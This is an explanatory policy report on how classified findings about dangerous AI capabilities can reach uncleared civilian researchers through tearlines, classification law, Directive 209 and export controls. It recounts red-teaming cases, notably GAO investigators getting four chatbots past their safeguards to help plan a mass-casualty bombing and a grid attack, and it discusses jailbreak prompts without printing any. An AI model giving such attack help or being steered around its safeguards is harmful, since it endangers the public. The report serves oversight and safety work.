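# Tearline Reports: Sharing Classified Findings About Dangerous AI With Civilian Researchers

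## Secret findings and the civilians who could use them

A tearline is the part of a secret intelligence report that gives its substance without revealing how an agency obtained the information. Officials can tear it off, "literally or figuratively", in the words of the Federation of American Scientists' *DNI Directive Promotes Use of "Tearline" Documents*, and pass it to people who may not see the rest. Tearlines may also be useful for sharing the results of AI tests. Governments now test the most capable AI models for their ability to help with biological, chemical, nuclear or major cyber attacks, and these tests can produce findings that governments keep secret. Most of the people who could act on such findings hold no security clearance, including staff at the company that trained the model, who could repair it, and researchers at testing organisations and universities, who could study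 why it failed.

A test by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), the audit arm of the US Congress, shows a mild form of the difficulty. In spring 2026, GAO investigators posed as ordinary users of ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok. They randomly chose two of the chatbots to help plan a bombing meant to cause mass casualties and two to help plan an attack on the electrical grid, according to MeriTalk's *GAO Finds 4 AI Platforms Helped Plan Attacks During Testing* (2026). All four had safeguards, but the investigators got past them and obtained usable information from each chatbot in under 12 hours. GAO's Kevin Walsh said in Cybernews' *Government investigators got four AI chatbots to plan terror attacks in hours* that a bomb squad commander read one of the recipes and confirmed that the device would detonate.

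GAO published its findings on 18 November, after what Walsh called a "rigorous internal debate" about whether to release them. It left out the prompts, the techniques for defeating the safeguards and the name of the model behind each result because it feared that others could repeat the experiments, according to IBTimes UK's *US Watchdog Got Four Popular AI Chatbots To Help Plan Terror Attacks* (2026). Scripps News' *Generative AI can plan attacks, according to government report* says that Anthropic, which makes Claude, had written to GAO in October to ask for any further detail it could share "so that we can reproduce the results". Legislators could use the report as published, but it was much less useful to an engineer trying to repair Claude. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, had the requests behind 325 of the responses and reran them on its newer model, GPT-6 Astra, which generally refused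 more often or gave safer answers, IBTimes UK reported. GAO did not independently verify that result, but nobody can run such a test without the prompts.

The GAO findings warrant some caution. GAO ran only four tests, one for each model, and its investigators filled out the plans using outside sources and their own experience. According to FedScoop's *Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, and Grok produced viable terror plans in test* (2026), Anthropic objected that GAO had no baseline for what a person could do without a chatbot, and so could not measure "uplift", the extra help that a model provides. GAO said it withheld the prompts for safety, so security clearances were not the issue. If an intelligence agency had run the tests and its experts had judged the answers against secret knowledge of how a weapon works, the result might be secret too. In that case, Anthropic's uncleared engineers could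 not ordinarily read the full report, even if the agency wanted them to have it.

Something similar has happened with computer intrusion. In June 2026 an unnamed US official told the Associated Press that Anthropic had worked with intelligence agencies to test its Mythos model on highly sensitive government systems, and that the model had identified vulnerabilities within hours. NDTV published the account in *Anthropic's Mythos Model Found Vulnerabilities In Classified US Government Systems*. Senator Mark Warner had already told a hearing that the tool "broke into almost all of our classified systems". The official was more careful, saying that finding the flaws within hours did not mean the model could exploit them in that time. The National Security Agency and Anthropic declined to comment. The difference between finding a flaw and exploiting it matters a great deal to safety researchers,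 but on this point outsiders had only Warner's statement and the anonymous official's caveat.

### Levels, clearance and need to know

The US government classifies information at three levels under the Obama administration's *Executive Order 13526* (2009). Officials mark information Confidential if they expect its unauthorized disclosure to damage national security, Secret if they expect serious damage, and Top Secret if they expect exceptionally grave damage. The official who classifies it must be able to identify or describe that damage. The level therefore reflects the expected harm from disclosure, which need not match how alarming the finding is. An agency could classify a mild result as Top Secret because it came from a well-placed informant, and leave a much worse result unclassified because anyone with a chatbot account could reproduce it.

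A person must meet three conditions to read classified information. An agency head, or someone the head designates, must have found the person eligible, which is roughly what people mean by a clearance. The person must have signed a nondisclosure agreement. The person must also have a "need to know". Under the Obama administration's definition, this means someone in the executive branch has determined that the person requires the specific information to perform or assist in "a lawful and authorized governmental function". Even an engineer with a Top Secret clearance therefore has no right to browse classified information. The definition is awkward for AI companies because repairing a commercial chatbot is not obviously a governmental function, although an agency could reasonably hold that an engineer who does it is assisting in one.

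Intelligence agencies keep much of their information secret to protect "sources and methods", the people, devices and techniques they use to obtain it. For example, an informant inside a terrorist group might report that the group's chemist has been asking a chatbot for help. If only three people in the group know this, a public warning that repeats it could expose the informant even if it names no one. Executive Order 13526 lists both intelligence sources and methods and the development, production or use of weapons of mass destruction as grounds for classification, and a report about the chemist could fall under both.

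### Sanitizing, downgrading and declassifying

Suppose the informant's five-page report is Top Secret. To sanitize it, an analyst writes a new text that leaves out the group, the chemist and the informant, perhaps a single sentence saying that terrorists have sought help from commercial chatbots in making a chemical agent. The original report stays Top Secret, but the new text is classified by its own content and may be Secret or unclassified. Tearlines are sanitized texts of this sort, and under the 2009 order officials are to prepare versions at the lowest possible classification level, or unclassified ones, whenever practicable.

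When an official downgrades the five-page report from Top Secret to Secret, its text stays the same. More people with clearances may then read it, but an engineer without one still may not.

Declassification takes the report out of the classification system altogether. Years later, when the informant is safe and the group is gone, an official with the proper authority may decide that the five pages no longer need protection. The report can also lose its classification automatically, on a date or after an event that officials set when they classified it. Records of permanent historical value generally lose theirs after 25 years, though agency heads may exempt information that would expose an informant or help someone make weapons of mass destruction. A leak does not declassify the report, even if a newspaper prints all five pages.

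People also use "downgraded report" loosely for a sanitized text released at a lower level than the original, which can hide a choice that matters to an AI company. The sanitized sentence could reach everyone on the staff but would tell them very little, while the five pages at Secret would keep all their detail but reach only the few employees with clearances.

### When the substance is the danger

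Removing references to the informant protects the informant, but it does not reduce the danger of the information itself. In *Information Hazards*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2011) named this danger an "information hazard" and defined it as a risk that arises when true information spreads, or might spread, and causes harm or enables someone to cause it.

Read literally, the definition also covers the exposed informant, since an informant's name is true information that enables others to do harm. An editor can remove that danger by deleting every trace of the informant, and the rest of the report can then circulate without hurting that person. But if the report also contains the chemist's question to the chatbot and the answer that solved his problem, deleting names does not make the answer any safer. A reader with no idea where the answer came from could use it just as well, and the people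 it puts at risk have no connection with the intelligence operation. In the GAO case, the danger came entirely from the content itself. GAO's investigators had typed requests into public products, so there was no secret source to protect, but GAO still had to decide what to leave out.

Instructions are the clearest example, though an idea alone may sometimes be enough. Officials were uneasy about this well before the GAO test. Mary Ellen Callahan, who then ran the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) office for countering weapons of mass destruction, was asked about AI and dangerous inventions in an interview published in 2024 as FedScoop's *DHS official*. She answered, "We don't want to give people ideas." Presidential advisers had recommended publishing her office's report on AI and chemical and biological threats. The Energy Department was meanwhile preparing a classified report on AI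 and nuclear threats.

This is hard for an AI company because the dangerous passage is often also the useful one. An engineer trying to fix a safeguard would first ask for the prompt that defeated it, and an attacker would want the same prompt to get past the safeguard.

### Who the civilian readers are

A developer (a company that trains the most capable models) may employ some people with clearances, and work like the Mythos test on government systems presumably depends on them. If the agency accepts their need to know, they can read the classified report and compare it with the company's own records. But colleagues without clearances will usually have to make any resulting change to the model, and the cleared employees cannot tell them the reason for it.

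Companies also set their own tiers of access, separate from these government clearances. *Pre-Deployment Information Sharing* (Pistillo and Stix, 2024) describes Anthropic's policy at the time, under which ordinary staff would get a redacted summary of the company's reports on what a model can do, and a subset of staff would get a minimally redacted version. So at least one developer had already planned to write up the same finding at two levels of detail.

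A developer's uncleared staff have the richest material, including the model itself and the misuse classifiers, programs that screen its inputs or outputs for dangerous requests. They may also have records of what customers typed. For Fable 5, a more restricted version of Mythos 5 released in June 2026, Anthropic required 30-day retention of customer data so that it could study and block jailbreaks, which are methods of getting around a model's safeguards, according to a company statement reproduced in IT-Online's *Anthropic responds to Fable 5, Mythos 5 suspension* (2026). An engineer who knew the date and rough content of a dangerous exchange might find it in such records. If the warning took as long as GAO's, from spring to November, the exchange would probably be gone unless something had flagged it earlier. These employees are more likely to lack knowledge of weapons. A 2024 DHS report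 listed "inconsistent access" to chemical and biological threat expertise among the sources of risk, according to FedScoop's *DHS releases AI chemical safety recommendations, building off voluntary White House pledges*.

Some uncleared employees, probably many at the largest developers, are foreign nationals, and US agencies do not ordinarily grant them clearances. Export controls can also bar them from access. On 12 June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for every foreign national, including the company's own employees. To comply, Anthropic disabled both models for all customers. The government's letter gave no specific details of the security concern, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026).

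That concern may not have come from a government test. Amazon and other technology companies reportedly gave the tip about a jailbreak, and the jailbreak's severity was unconfirmed when The Decoder's *The US government may be asking Anthropic the impossible* appeared. The episode still shows what a developer can do with specifics. Once Anthropic's staff had seen a demonstration of the technique, they could identify the software flaws it had found, judge them minor and already known, and check that other public models found them too. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that conclusion. However, more than 100 security experts and executives made a related point in an open letter, arguing that the company's models were good at finding flaws but not uniquely so.

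Independent evaluators test models they did not train. Before the launch of Fable 5, several private organisations, the US government, the UK's AI Security Institute and Anthropic's own teams spent thousands of hours in total attacking its safeguards. Evaluators can run the same test on several developers' models and may get access before release, but they do not normally see customer records. They may also be unaware of what a government has found in parallel. Pistillo and Stix noted that an October 2024 national security memorandum instructed the US AI Safety Institute, now the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), to set up voluntary unclassified testing of models, and other agencies to set up complementary classified testing. An evaluator without clearance could compare results with the unclassified programme and never learn that classified testing had found something both had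 missed. DHS suggested a partial remedy that year, which was to train evaluators in specific high-risk materials and the ways of spreading them if they underwent background checks or obtained clearances.

Academic researchers with laboratory expertise, such as virologists and chemists, can judge whether a model helped with a step that defeats most amateurs or one that any student could manage. GAO similarly needed a bomb squad commander to make sense of a recipe. A few researchers have special access to models. Anthropic offered Mythos 5 to selected biologists, along with cyber defenders and infrastructure providers, according to Verdict's *Anthropic suspends Fable 5, Mythos 5 access for foreign nationals*. Most researchers have only the public version of a commercial model, and they cannot see customer records or change the model's safeguards. Their careers also depend on publishing, so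 an agency that gives them a text should expect its contents to spread. Their citizenship may matter more than where they work. The June directive also applied to foreign nationals in the United States, so a German postdoc in Boston was in the same position as a colleague in Berlin.

Before an agency writes a version of a secret finding about a model for any of these people, it has two questions to settle. The first is whether the version would be useful, meaning that an engineer could locate and fix the fault, or a researcher could reproduce and explain it, using only the released text and what they already have. The second is whether the version would be safe if it reached readers the agency never meant it for.

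## How findings about AI become classified, and who can release them

The same fact about an AI model can be secret in a government file and public on a company's website. RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier* cites an account by Anthropic that in late 2025 a Chinese state-sponsored group used a commercially available model to automate most of an operation against about thirty targets. Anthropic was free to publish what it had learned from its own service. If the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, had learned the same facts by reading the group's messages, it would almost certainly have classified its report to protect the interception, even if every sentence about the model matched Anthropic's.

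The government learns about AI models from intelligence on foreign users, its own tests, and what developers tell it in confidence. The source of a finding largely determines whether officials may classify it and whose permission they need to release it.

### Testing under Executive Order 14409

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), on 2 June 2026. It gave the Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency 60 days to set up a voluntary framework for developers and a classified process for benchmarking models, which means scoring them on a fixed set of tasks. The process measures "advanced cyber capabilities". The NSA's director, after consulting other officials, determines which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models".

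A developer that joins the framework can ask the government whether a model still in development is covered. If it is, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners", whom the company and the government choose together. Those partners may get access well before a public launch. The order rules out any mandatory licence for releasing a model.

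If the NSA's testers found that a model could break into a common type of industrial controller without human help, their result would probably be classified because it would reveal something about the secret tasks. The order directs agencies to share their assessments with "AI developers and researchers as appropriate", but it sets no deadline and does not require an unclassified version. It also creates no rights that anyone can enforce in court, so a researcher could not use it to demand the result.

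The benchmark covers only computer intrusion. If a government biologist found that a model could help someone grow a pathogen, the process would not apply, though officials could still classify the finding under the general rules. The America First Policy Institute's *Under the Radar* proposes similar benchmarks for biological weapons and other dangers once models become sufficiently capable in those areas.

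Outsiders know little about how far the testing has got. In August the NSA's deputy director, Tim Kosiba, said that the agency wanted "access to all the models", but Defense One's *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* noted that his remarks did not establish that the early-access programme was fully running. A few weeks later OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that his company had submitted its Astra model and found the process "productive". OpenAI disclosed this voluntarily. Neither the companies nor the administration have to publish the results or even disclose who took part, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

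### The framework the White House kept back

The White House said on 3 August that it had finished the voluntary framework. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) pointed out that Trump's order had made only the benchmark and the threshold secret. Policymakers expected to see details of the rest. A White House official conceded that some material was unclassified but said "that doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone".

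*The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic reviewed a draft of the framework. Officials presented the final version to selected companies in early August but did not let them scan or photograph it, so those companies were essentially relying on memory, according to Axios' *Trump AI framework lacks public incident reporting guidelines* (2026). Most of what the public knows about the contents comes from anonymous sources, who told Axios that the framework covers closed-source models that have state-of-the-art capabilities and pose national security risks, but does not clearly define "state-of-the-art" (*Inside Trump's AI framework*, 2026). The framework leaves out open models, whose files anyone can download. People in the industry told Semafor that companies outside the briefing might not volunteer for review because they knew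 too little about it.

Five Democratic senators wrote to six senior officials on the day the White House announced that the framework was ready. They asked for "an unclassified response, with a classified annex if necessary" within 30 days (Office of Senator Schiff, 2026). That format works much like a tearline, since anyone can read the main text and the secret part is sent separately. Among their nine questions, the senators asked how officials would distinguish an isolated jailbreak from a repairable flaw or an unacceptable capability, whether independent experts could take part in the benchmarking, and how a company could submit technical evidence and appeal a restriction.

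The 30 days ended in early September. No answer appears to have become public by early December, although the administration may have replied privately. Two Democratic senators pressed officials again in October, this time about the industry's influence on the framework, according to Gold (2026) in *Democrats press White House on still-secret AI framework*. A week later the framework was still unpublished, and Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, listed who had access to it among the unanswered questions.

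There is good reason for some of the secrecy. Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models* noted that detailed hacking tasks could help attackers evaluate or improve their own systems. Developers could also train a model on published tasks, deliberately or by accident, which would make its score a poor measure of its real ability. An opinion column in Semafor added that early knowledge of what models can do may help the government in both cyber attack and defence, so the government would want to keep that knowledge private anyway. A writer for Just Security called the benchmark a "sturdy foundation" for reviewing models and complained mainly that the review was not binding.

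These arguments justify hiding the tasks, and perhaps the threshold. They are much weaker reasons for hiding the framework, which presumably consists largely of rules about which models companies submit and what happens next. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and 27 other organisations made roughly this distinction in a letter to Trump on 9 September. They accepted that the government might have to withhold some portions but asked it to release the standards, requirements, structure and operational details. Keeping even the threshold secret has a drawback, since it gives officials some room to widen or narrow their review without public notice, as the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) observed. RUSI contrasts the American approach with that of the European Union, whose AI Office can demand access to models and evaluate them under powers set out in a published statute. A government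 can publish its power to test a model without publishing the test questions, so the American government could probably release most of its framework at little risk.

### What developers disclose in private

Developers often know about a dangerous capability before any agency does. As of early 2026, companies' internal models were about two months ahead of their public ones, according to the America First Policy Institute, an advocacy group sympathetic to the administration. The institute worries that, because the 30-day access period depends on a planned release, a company could keep a model for its own staff and the government might never learn what it could do. The institute proposes, among other measures, that companies report periodically, perhaps monthly, to the NSA, the Treasury and CAISI. The reports could include benchmark scores and vulnerabilities in the models.

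Regular reporting would give the agencies earlier warning, but it would also send them a steady flow of private test results. Because the agencies classify much of what they hold, a company might reasonably ask whether it could still publish a result after handing it over. Trump's AI order, Executive Order 14409, does not settle this, because it calls for a classified process without defining what officials may classify. Those rules are in Executive Order 13526, the 2009 order that also sets the three classification levels. That order stays in force until a president revokes or replaces it, and Trump's AI order does neither.

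### The tests for classifying a finding

Under the 2009 order, only officials with "original classification authority" can decide to classify new information. The president and vice president have it, as do agency heads and others whom the president designates, and they can delegate it in writing to subordinates. Most people who mark a document Secret neither have this authority nor need it, because they carry over the markings of an existing document or follow a classification guide that an authorised official has approved. For example, the NSA could adopt a guide that makes every result on the cyber benchmark Secret. A junior tester would then mark each new result Secret without anyone assessing what harm releasing it would do.

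The government must also own or control the information, have produced it, or have had someone else produce it on its behalf. This requirement does the most to protect private research, and it applies no matter how dangerous the information is.

The information must then fall within one of eight categories. Most alarming AI findings fit the category for weapons of mass destruction or the one for "scientific, technological, or economic matters relating to the national security". A test of whether a model can help with nerve agents would fit both. No category is specific to hacking, but a hacking result could qualify as a scientific or technological matter, or under the category that covers the vulnerabilities and capabilities of systems relating to national security. A finding that a British government institute supplied in confidence could count as foreign government information, and officials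 must presume that unauthorized disclosure of such information would cause damage.

Even then, the official must be able to describe the expected damage, and must leave the information unclassified if there is significant doubt about the need to classify it. Officials may not classify information to hide a breach of the law or to spare an agency embarrassment, so they could not classify a poor result on a test of the government's own AI system just because it looked bad.

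The order also bars officials from classifying basic research information that is "not clearly related to the national security". A mathematical study of why safety training fails on unfamiliar requests would have a good claim to this protection. An experiment on whether a model can help someone aerosolise anthrax would have almost none, since it is applied work with an obvious link to weapons. Many safety studies lie between these. If a university team used anthrax questions to investigate a general weakness in refusals, its method could be basic research while some of its transcripts were not. The Reagan administration's National Security Decision Directive 189 (1985) set the policy that results of federally funded fundamental research at universities should stay unrestricted as far as possible, and that the government should use classification where it needs control.

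### Whether officials can classify a developer's own result

Suppose biologists at an AI company find that its new model can correct the mistakes that usually stop amateurs from growing a dangerous virus. They used the company's computers and money, and no government material. The finding falls within a category of information that can be classified, and disclosing it could do great damage, but officials cannot classify it because the government did not produce it and does not own or control it. The company may publish the result or keep it private, subject to other laws.

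The answer is less clear if the company sends the result to CAISI. The 2009 order defines control as the originating agency's power to regulate access to information. Here the company originated the information, so the most natural reading is that CAISI gains no control over it by receiving a copy. But CAISI's experts might write a memo confirming that the model's advice is correct and adding that a foreign weapons programme took years to discover the same technique. The government can classify that memo because it produced the assessment. The company could still publish its original finding, but its cleared employees could not reveal that the government had confirmed it.

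A government contract would have a much larger effect. If an agency pays for the test, the company produces the result "for" the government, and officials can classify it from the start. A contractor who thinks a new result may need classifying must protect it and send it to the responsible agency, which has 30 days to decide. If the company also ran its model on secret questions supplied by the NSA, its cleared staff would have to copy the questions' classification markings onto any answers that revealed the questions, even though the company owns the model.

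The voluntary framework may restrict companies in another way. Under Executive Order 14409, the government's access to a model is subject to nondisclosure requirements whose terms are not public. These requirements may mainly stop government testers from leaking a company's trade secrets. If they also bind the company, the agreement it signed could prevent it from publishing even an unclassified result. A developer that wants to stay free to publish would do well to finish and write up its own test before it accepts government questions, money or assessments.

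### Who can release it

The official who classified a finding can declassify it while still in the same post. A successor or supervisor can also declassify it if they have classification authority, as can anyone to whom the agency has delegated the power in writing. The Director of National Intelligence, who oversees the intelligence agencies, may also declassify information about their sources, methods or activities after consulting the agency that produced it. CAISI could not release an NSA finding on its own.

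A useful report may have several originators. Suppose it combines an intercepted message, a British laboratory's result and CAISI's analysis of the model. The NSA would have to agree to release the message, and American officials would normally seek Britain's consent to release the laboratory's result. CAISI might fairly quickly get permission to publish its analysis, but the analysis might make little sense without the other two parts.

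Officials are supposed to declassify information once it no longer meets the tests for classification. In exceptional cases, an agency head or senior official may declassify information that still meets them, if the public interest in disclosure outweighs the need for protection. A finding that an AI model was already helping people plan attacks might qualify, though this power is better suited to releasing a warning about the model than details that would help someone carry out an attack.

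Outside researchers can take the slower route of asking an agency to review a classified document for declassification, and can appeal to an interagency panel if it refuses. The request must describe the document well enough for the agency to find it, which someone who has never heard of the finding is unlikely to manage. The order encourages people with authorised access to challenge a classification when they believe in good faith that it is wrong. A cleared employee at a developer might therefore be better placed than an academic to get a paragraph released, especially if the employee could show that the same fact was already public.

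Declassifying a finding also does not oblige the agency to publish it. The White House kept its August framework from the public without classifying it, and an agency can withhold an unclassified test result because it contains a company's trade secrets or other sensitive information.

### Why nuclear findings are different

The Atomic Energy Act of 1954, rather than the 2009 order, governs nuclear-weapons information. The act defines Restricted Data as all data on the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons, the production of special nuclear material such as plutonium or enriched uranium, and the use of that material to produce energy. The definition excludes data the government has declassified or removed from the category. People often call Restricted Data "born secret" because it falls under the act from the moment it exists, without an official having to decide that it is secret.

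The definition does not mention who produced the data, and the government has long held that it includes private work. In 1979 the government sued to stop the magazine *The Progressive* from printing an article on how a hydrogen bomb works. The author, Howard Morland, had no clearance and had pieced the design together from public sources and interviews. A federal judge blocked publication, but the government dropped the case after a newspaper printed similar information. As a result, no higher court ruled on whether this use of the act was constitutional. In 2001 the Energy Department used the act to classify information about a laser method of enriching uranium that the Australian company Silex had developed.

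This removes the main protection a developer has elsewhere. If its engineers ask a model to design a bomb component and the answer is correct, they may have produced Restricted Data on the company's own servers without any government involvement. They may also be unable to tell, because the people who could confirm the answer hold clearances and are not allowed to discuss it with them. No court appears to have decided whether the act covers text that a machine composed from public material. Developers can still work with the government, as Anthropic did to build a classifier for nuclear conversations, but a company that wants to probe this subject thoroughly has reason to involve the Energy Department before it starts.

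An ordinary declassification decision cannot release Restricted Data. The 2009 order leaves the Atomic Energy Act's rules in place, and its automatic declassification after 25 years does not cover this data. The Energy Department must decide that the data can be published without undue risk, and it needs the Defense Department's agreement if the information is mainly about the military use of nuclear weapons. The two departments can also move that kind of information into a category called "Formerly Restricted Data", which is still classified despite its name. An intelligence agency that wrote a tearline about a chatbot's nuclear advice would have to leave out any Restricted Data or get it declassified under the Act's rules, even if the agency had no source left to protect.

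### When the colleague is a foreign national

Showing a finding to a colleague can be illegal even if the finding is unclassified and privately owned. Under the Commerce Department's Export Administration Regulations, giving controlled technology to a foreign person inside the United States counts as an export to that person's country, known as a "deemed export". A conversation or a look at a screen can count. Permanent US residents and people with refugee status or asylum are not considered foreign persons, so the rule covers a German researcher on a work visa but not one with a green card. Whether the researcher on the visa needs a licence depends on the technology and the country.

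The regulations control technology, which roughly means information necessary to develop, produce or use an item. The sentence "this model gives accurate advice on making a nerve agent" probably does not qualify, since it doesn't explain how to make one, but the transcript behind it might if it contained production details for a controlled chemical. The rules exempt some exchanges for reporting computer security vulnerabilities and responding to attacks, so that engineers can warn one another about a flaw without first applying for a licence. The State Department has separate rules for military technology, and the Energy Department has its own for nuclear assistance to foreigners.

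These restrictions could apply to much of a developer's staff. More than half of the researchers at the leading AI companies are foreign nationals, according to the America First Policy Institute, which cites its own research and wants tighter controls. The Commerce Department used export controls in its June 2026 order against Mythos 5 and Fable 5, but the legal basis was disputed. In May 2025, the government had cancelled a rule that would have created a specific control on the files containing a trained model. An essay in the Harvard Law Review noted the department's earlier position that potential access to information did not by itself count as releasing it, and added that a model's future outputs do not exist yet. These objections are weaker for a finished transcript, which already exists and which a colleague can read.

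Universities usually rely on two exclusions from export controls, one for published information and one for the results of fundamental research that the researchers intend to publish. Research loses the second exclusion if the researchers accept restrictions on their results for proprietary or national security reasons. For example, an agency might give a laboratory an unclassified summary of a finding on condition that the laboratory clear its follow-up paper with the agency and keep foreign students away from the work. If the laboratory agrees, its own results could come under export control. The exclusion also covers only what the laboratory discovers, so any controlled technology in the agency's summary would remain controlled, and a professor might need a licence to show it to a doctoral student from abroad.

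## How a tearline is written, requested and refused

The summary an agency might give that professor would probably begin as a tearline. American intelligence agencies have detailed rules for writing tearlines, and the main ones are in Intelligence Community Directive 209, which the Director of National Intelligence (DNI) signed on 6 September 2012.

### From a row of dashes to Directive 209

A tear line was originally the point in a report, usually a row of dashes, where the sanitized version began. The Director of Central Intelligence, who then oversaw the intelligence agencies, defined it this way in *Security Controls on the Dissemination of Intelligence Information* (1998) and told the agencies to use the format when they needed it to reach more readers.

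After the attacks of 11 September 2001, official inquiries criticised intelligence agencies for keeping information from one another. Congress responded with the Intelligence Reform and Terrorism Prevention Act of December 2004. Section 1016 required the president to issue guidelines for agencies to provide information in its "most shareable form". The act gave tearlines as an example, as the Federation of American Scientists pointed out. Congress seems to have assumed that most data would be safe to share once the source was removed, which is reasonable for a warning that someone plans to bomb a railway station.

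The Director of Central Intelligence had already issued guidelines for tearline reporting on 13 September 2004, three months before the act, which created the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI). In November 2007, ODNI issued a memorandum on tearlines for "unevaluated" domestic threats, meaning threats described in raw reports that analysts had not yet assessed. ODNI's Directive 209, *Tearline Production and Dissemination*, replaced both documents.

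Directive 209 appears to still be in force. In late July 2026, ODNI's *Intelligence Community Directives* listed it, in a library that ODNI describes as its "active, unclassified policies". The Federation of American Scientists' *Intelligence Community Directives*, a separate list with dates, showed no successor that month. But according to a banner on ODNI's page, the policies were under review for compliance with "Executive direction". ODNI has also archived that website and stopped updating it, so a later change might not appear there.

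### Which reports need a tearline

Directive 209 applies to the intelligence agencies, including the NSA and the intelligence offices of the FBI and the Department of Homeland Security. CAISI, which is part of the Commerce Department, is not one of them, so the directive would not require its testers to write a tearline if they found a dangerous capability themselves.

Intelligence agencies must generally issue a tearline with any report that contains "threat information", a phrase the directive does not define. An informant's account of terrorists trying to make a nerve agent clearly fits. A laboratory result showing that a model could help such people is less clear, because the testers have found a capability but no one who intends to use it. An agency might reasonably call that result a technical assessment and issue it without a tearline. Readers at other agencies would then have to ask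 for one.

The duty is more explicit for threat reports marked ORCON, or "originator controlled", which recipients may pass on only with the originator's consent. Agencies must send these out with tearlines, with five exceptions:

- National Intelligence Estimates, which give the agencies' joint judgment on a major question
- the President's Daily Brief
- sensitive series reporting
- "all-source" finished products, which combine several kinds of intelligence
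- periodic digests and compilations

The exception for all-source products could matter a good deal for AI. An informant's raw report needs a tearline, but a study that combines it with intercepted messages and laboratory tests does not, even though the study is more likely to explain what a model can do. ODNI's July 2012 guidance on ORCON, *Application of Dissemination Controls*, partly closes this gap. It requires originators who use the marking to separate sources and methods from the substance, through a tearline or other sanitizing, and it lists no exception for finished analyses. It also allows ORCON on assessments of cybersecurity risks and vulnerabilities, so the marking could well appear on results from the NSA's model tests.

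A tearline can still be classified. It must have looser limits on distribution than the original report and a lower classification "when possible", so an agency can meet the rule by writing a Secret tearline for a Top Secret report. An engineer without a clearance still could not read that tearline.

The directive requires an unclassified tearline for raw domestic threat reports that identify specific Americans, targets or places in the United States, or methods of attack. The rule works well for a truck bomb, because a stadium guard who knows about the truck can look for it. It is harder to apply when the method of attack involves a particular way of getting weapons advice from a chatbot, though an agency could presumably describe that in general terms.

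### What the writer may leave out

A tearline can be much shorter than the original report, but its facts and judgments must be consistent with the original. ODNI's *Maximizing the Utility of Analytic Products*, the 2017 version of Directive 208, requires the same consistency in confidence levels and the language of probability. If analysts judged with moderate confidence that a model would "probably" help an amateur, the tearline's writer could not strengthen that to "will", or weaken it to "might" to avoid alarming anyone.

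Neither directive deals clearly with omissions. If a model gave dangerous help in three tests out of forty, a tearline saying only that it "gave dangerous help" would be accurate, but most readers would imagine a weaker safeguard than the one the testers saw.

Directive 209 lists eight kinds of information that agencies may exclude. The examples here are invented.

| Information that agencies may exclude | Example in a report about AI |
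|---|---|
| Details that identify a source, and related operational information | The date on which an informant met his handler |
| Counterintelligence information | A foreign spy service's attempt to recruit an engineer at an AI company |
| Foreign government information that came with specific restrictions | A British test result that Britain asked Washington not to pass on |
| Covert action information | A secret American plan to disrupt a terrorist group's laboratory |
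| Information from sensitive liaison sources | A tip from a foreign service that cooperates quietly |
| Sensitive compartmented information, which agencies keep in specially restricted channels | A summary of the group's intercepted messages |
| Information that a court order bars agencies from sharing | Sealed evidence from a prosecution |
| Anything else that an agency's head exempts with the DNI's prior agreement | Possibly the prompt that defeated a model's safeguards |

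None of the first seven exclusions covers information just because a reader could use it to do harm. To keep a jailbreak out of all its tearlines, including classified ones, an agency would probably need the last exclusion, which requires the DNI's agreement. It might also argue that the "substance" of a finding does not include the exact wording of a prompt. Keeping the jailbreak out of an unclassified tearline is simpler. If the prompt is itself classified, nobody may put it there until an official with the necessary authority declassifies it.

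The markings on the original report can make a tearline easier to write. ODNI's *Classification and Control Markings System* (2009), an early version of Directive 710, requires analysts to mark each portion of a classified document, usually a paragraph, with its own level. A Top Secret report may therefore contain several Secret paragraphs, which the writer of a Secret tearline can copy almost unchanged. Analysts must also end every intelligence product with a contact for questions about sharing. ODNI issued a newer version of Directive 710 in 2013, and Executive Order 13526 separately requires portion marks.

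### Credibility labels and corrections

When a tearline passes on a raw domestic threat, the agency must label the source's credibility, even if the source is a member of the public who volunteered a tip. The label is "potentially credible" if the agency has a basis for judging the source credible, and "undetermined" if it has too little information to judge. The directive gives no label for a source the agency disbelieves. The agency must also include as much context about the source's credibility as it can without exposing the source.

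These labels suit informants better than laboratory tests. A safety researcher reading about a test of an AI model would want to know how many times the testers tried, whether they had a comparison group and who judged the answers. The label "potentially credible" would not convey these details, though an agency could supply them as context.

If an agency changes its assessment of a source's credibility or context, its head must see that the tearline's recipients hear about it "in a timely manner". This duty does not clearly apply when a finding changes but nothing about the source does. For example, an agency might report that a filter stops a dangerous request, and a second round of tests might show that it often fails. A developer relying on the tearline would urgently need to know. A 2020 memorandum in ODNI's *Intelligence Community Policy Memorandums* deals with revised or recalled intelligence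 products and may fill some of this gap. An agency can correct only the copies it knows about, so if a developer forwards an unclassified tearline to a university, the university may never see the correction.

### Making a request

If a report has no tearline, or its tearline leaves out what a reader needs, recipients may request a new one, even if the report is in an exempt category. The procedure is written for requests from other intelligence agencies. Each agency must name at least one contact for tearlines, and the requesting agency writes to the contact at the agency that originated the report.

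The requester must state who will receive the tearline and what they will use it for, and must mark the request as routine or urgent. The originator generally has seven calendar days to answer a routine request. It has 24 hours to answer an urgent one. An urgent request must involve an imminent or immediate threat to Americans or to the United States, including its critical infrastructure, and the requester must justify the urgency. If the originator itself recognises an imminent threat, it must start preparing a tearline at once.

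The seven-day response period would fit within the 30 days that Anthropic kept Fable 5's customer records, but it starts only when an agency asks. The directive also sets no penalty for a late answer.

Requesters may propose their own wording. This is probably the most useful provision for AI, because someone who knows how safeguards work can ask for a detail that an engineer needs but an intelligence analyst might not think important. The originator must look for ways to accommodate the proposal, but nobody may use the wording without the originator's approval.

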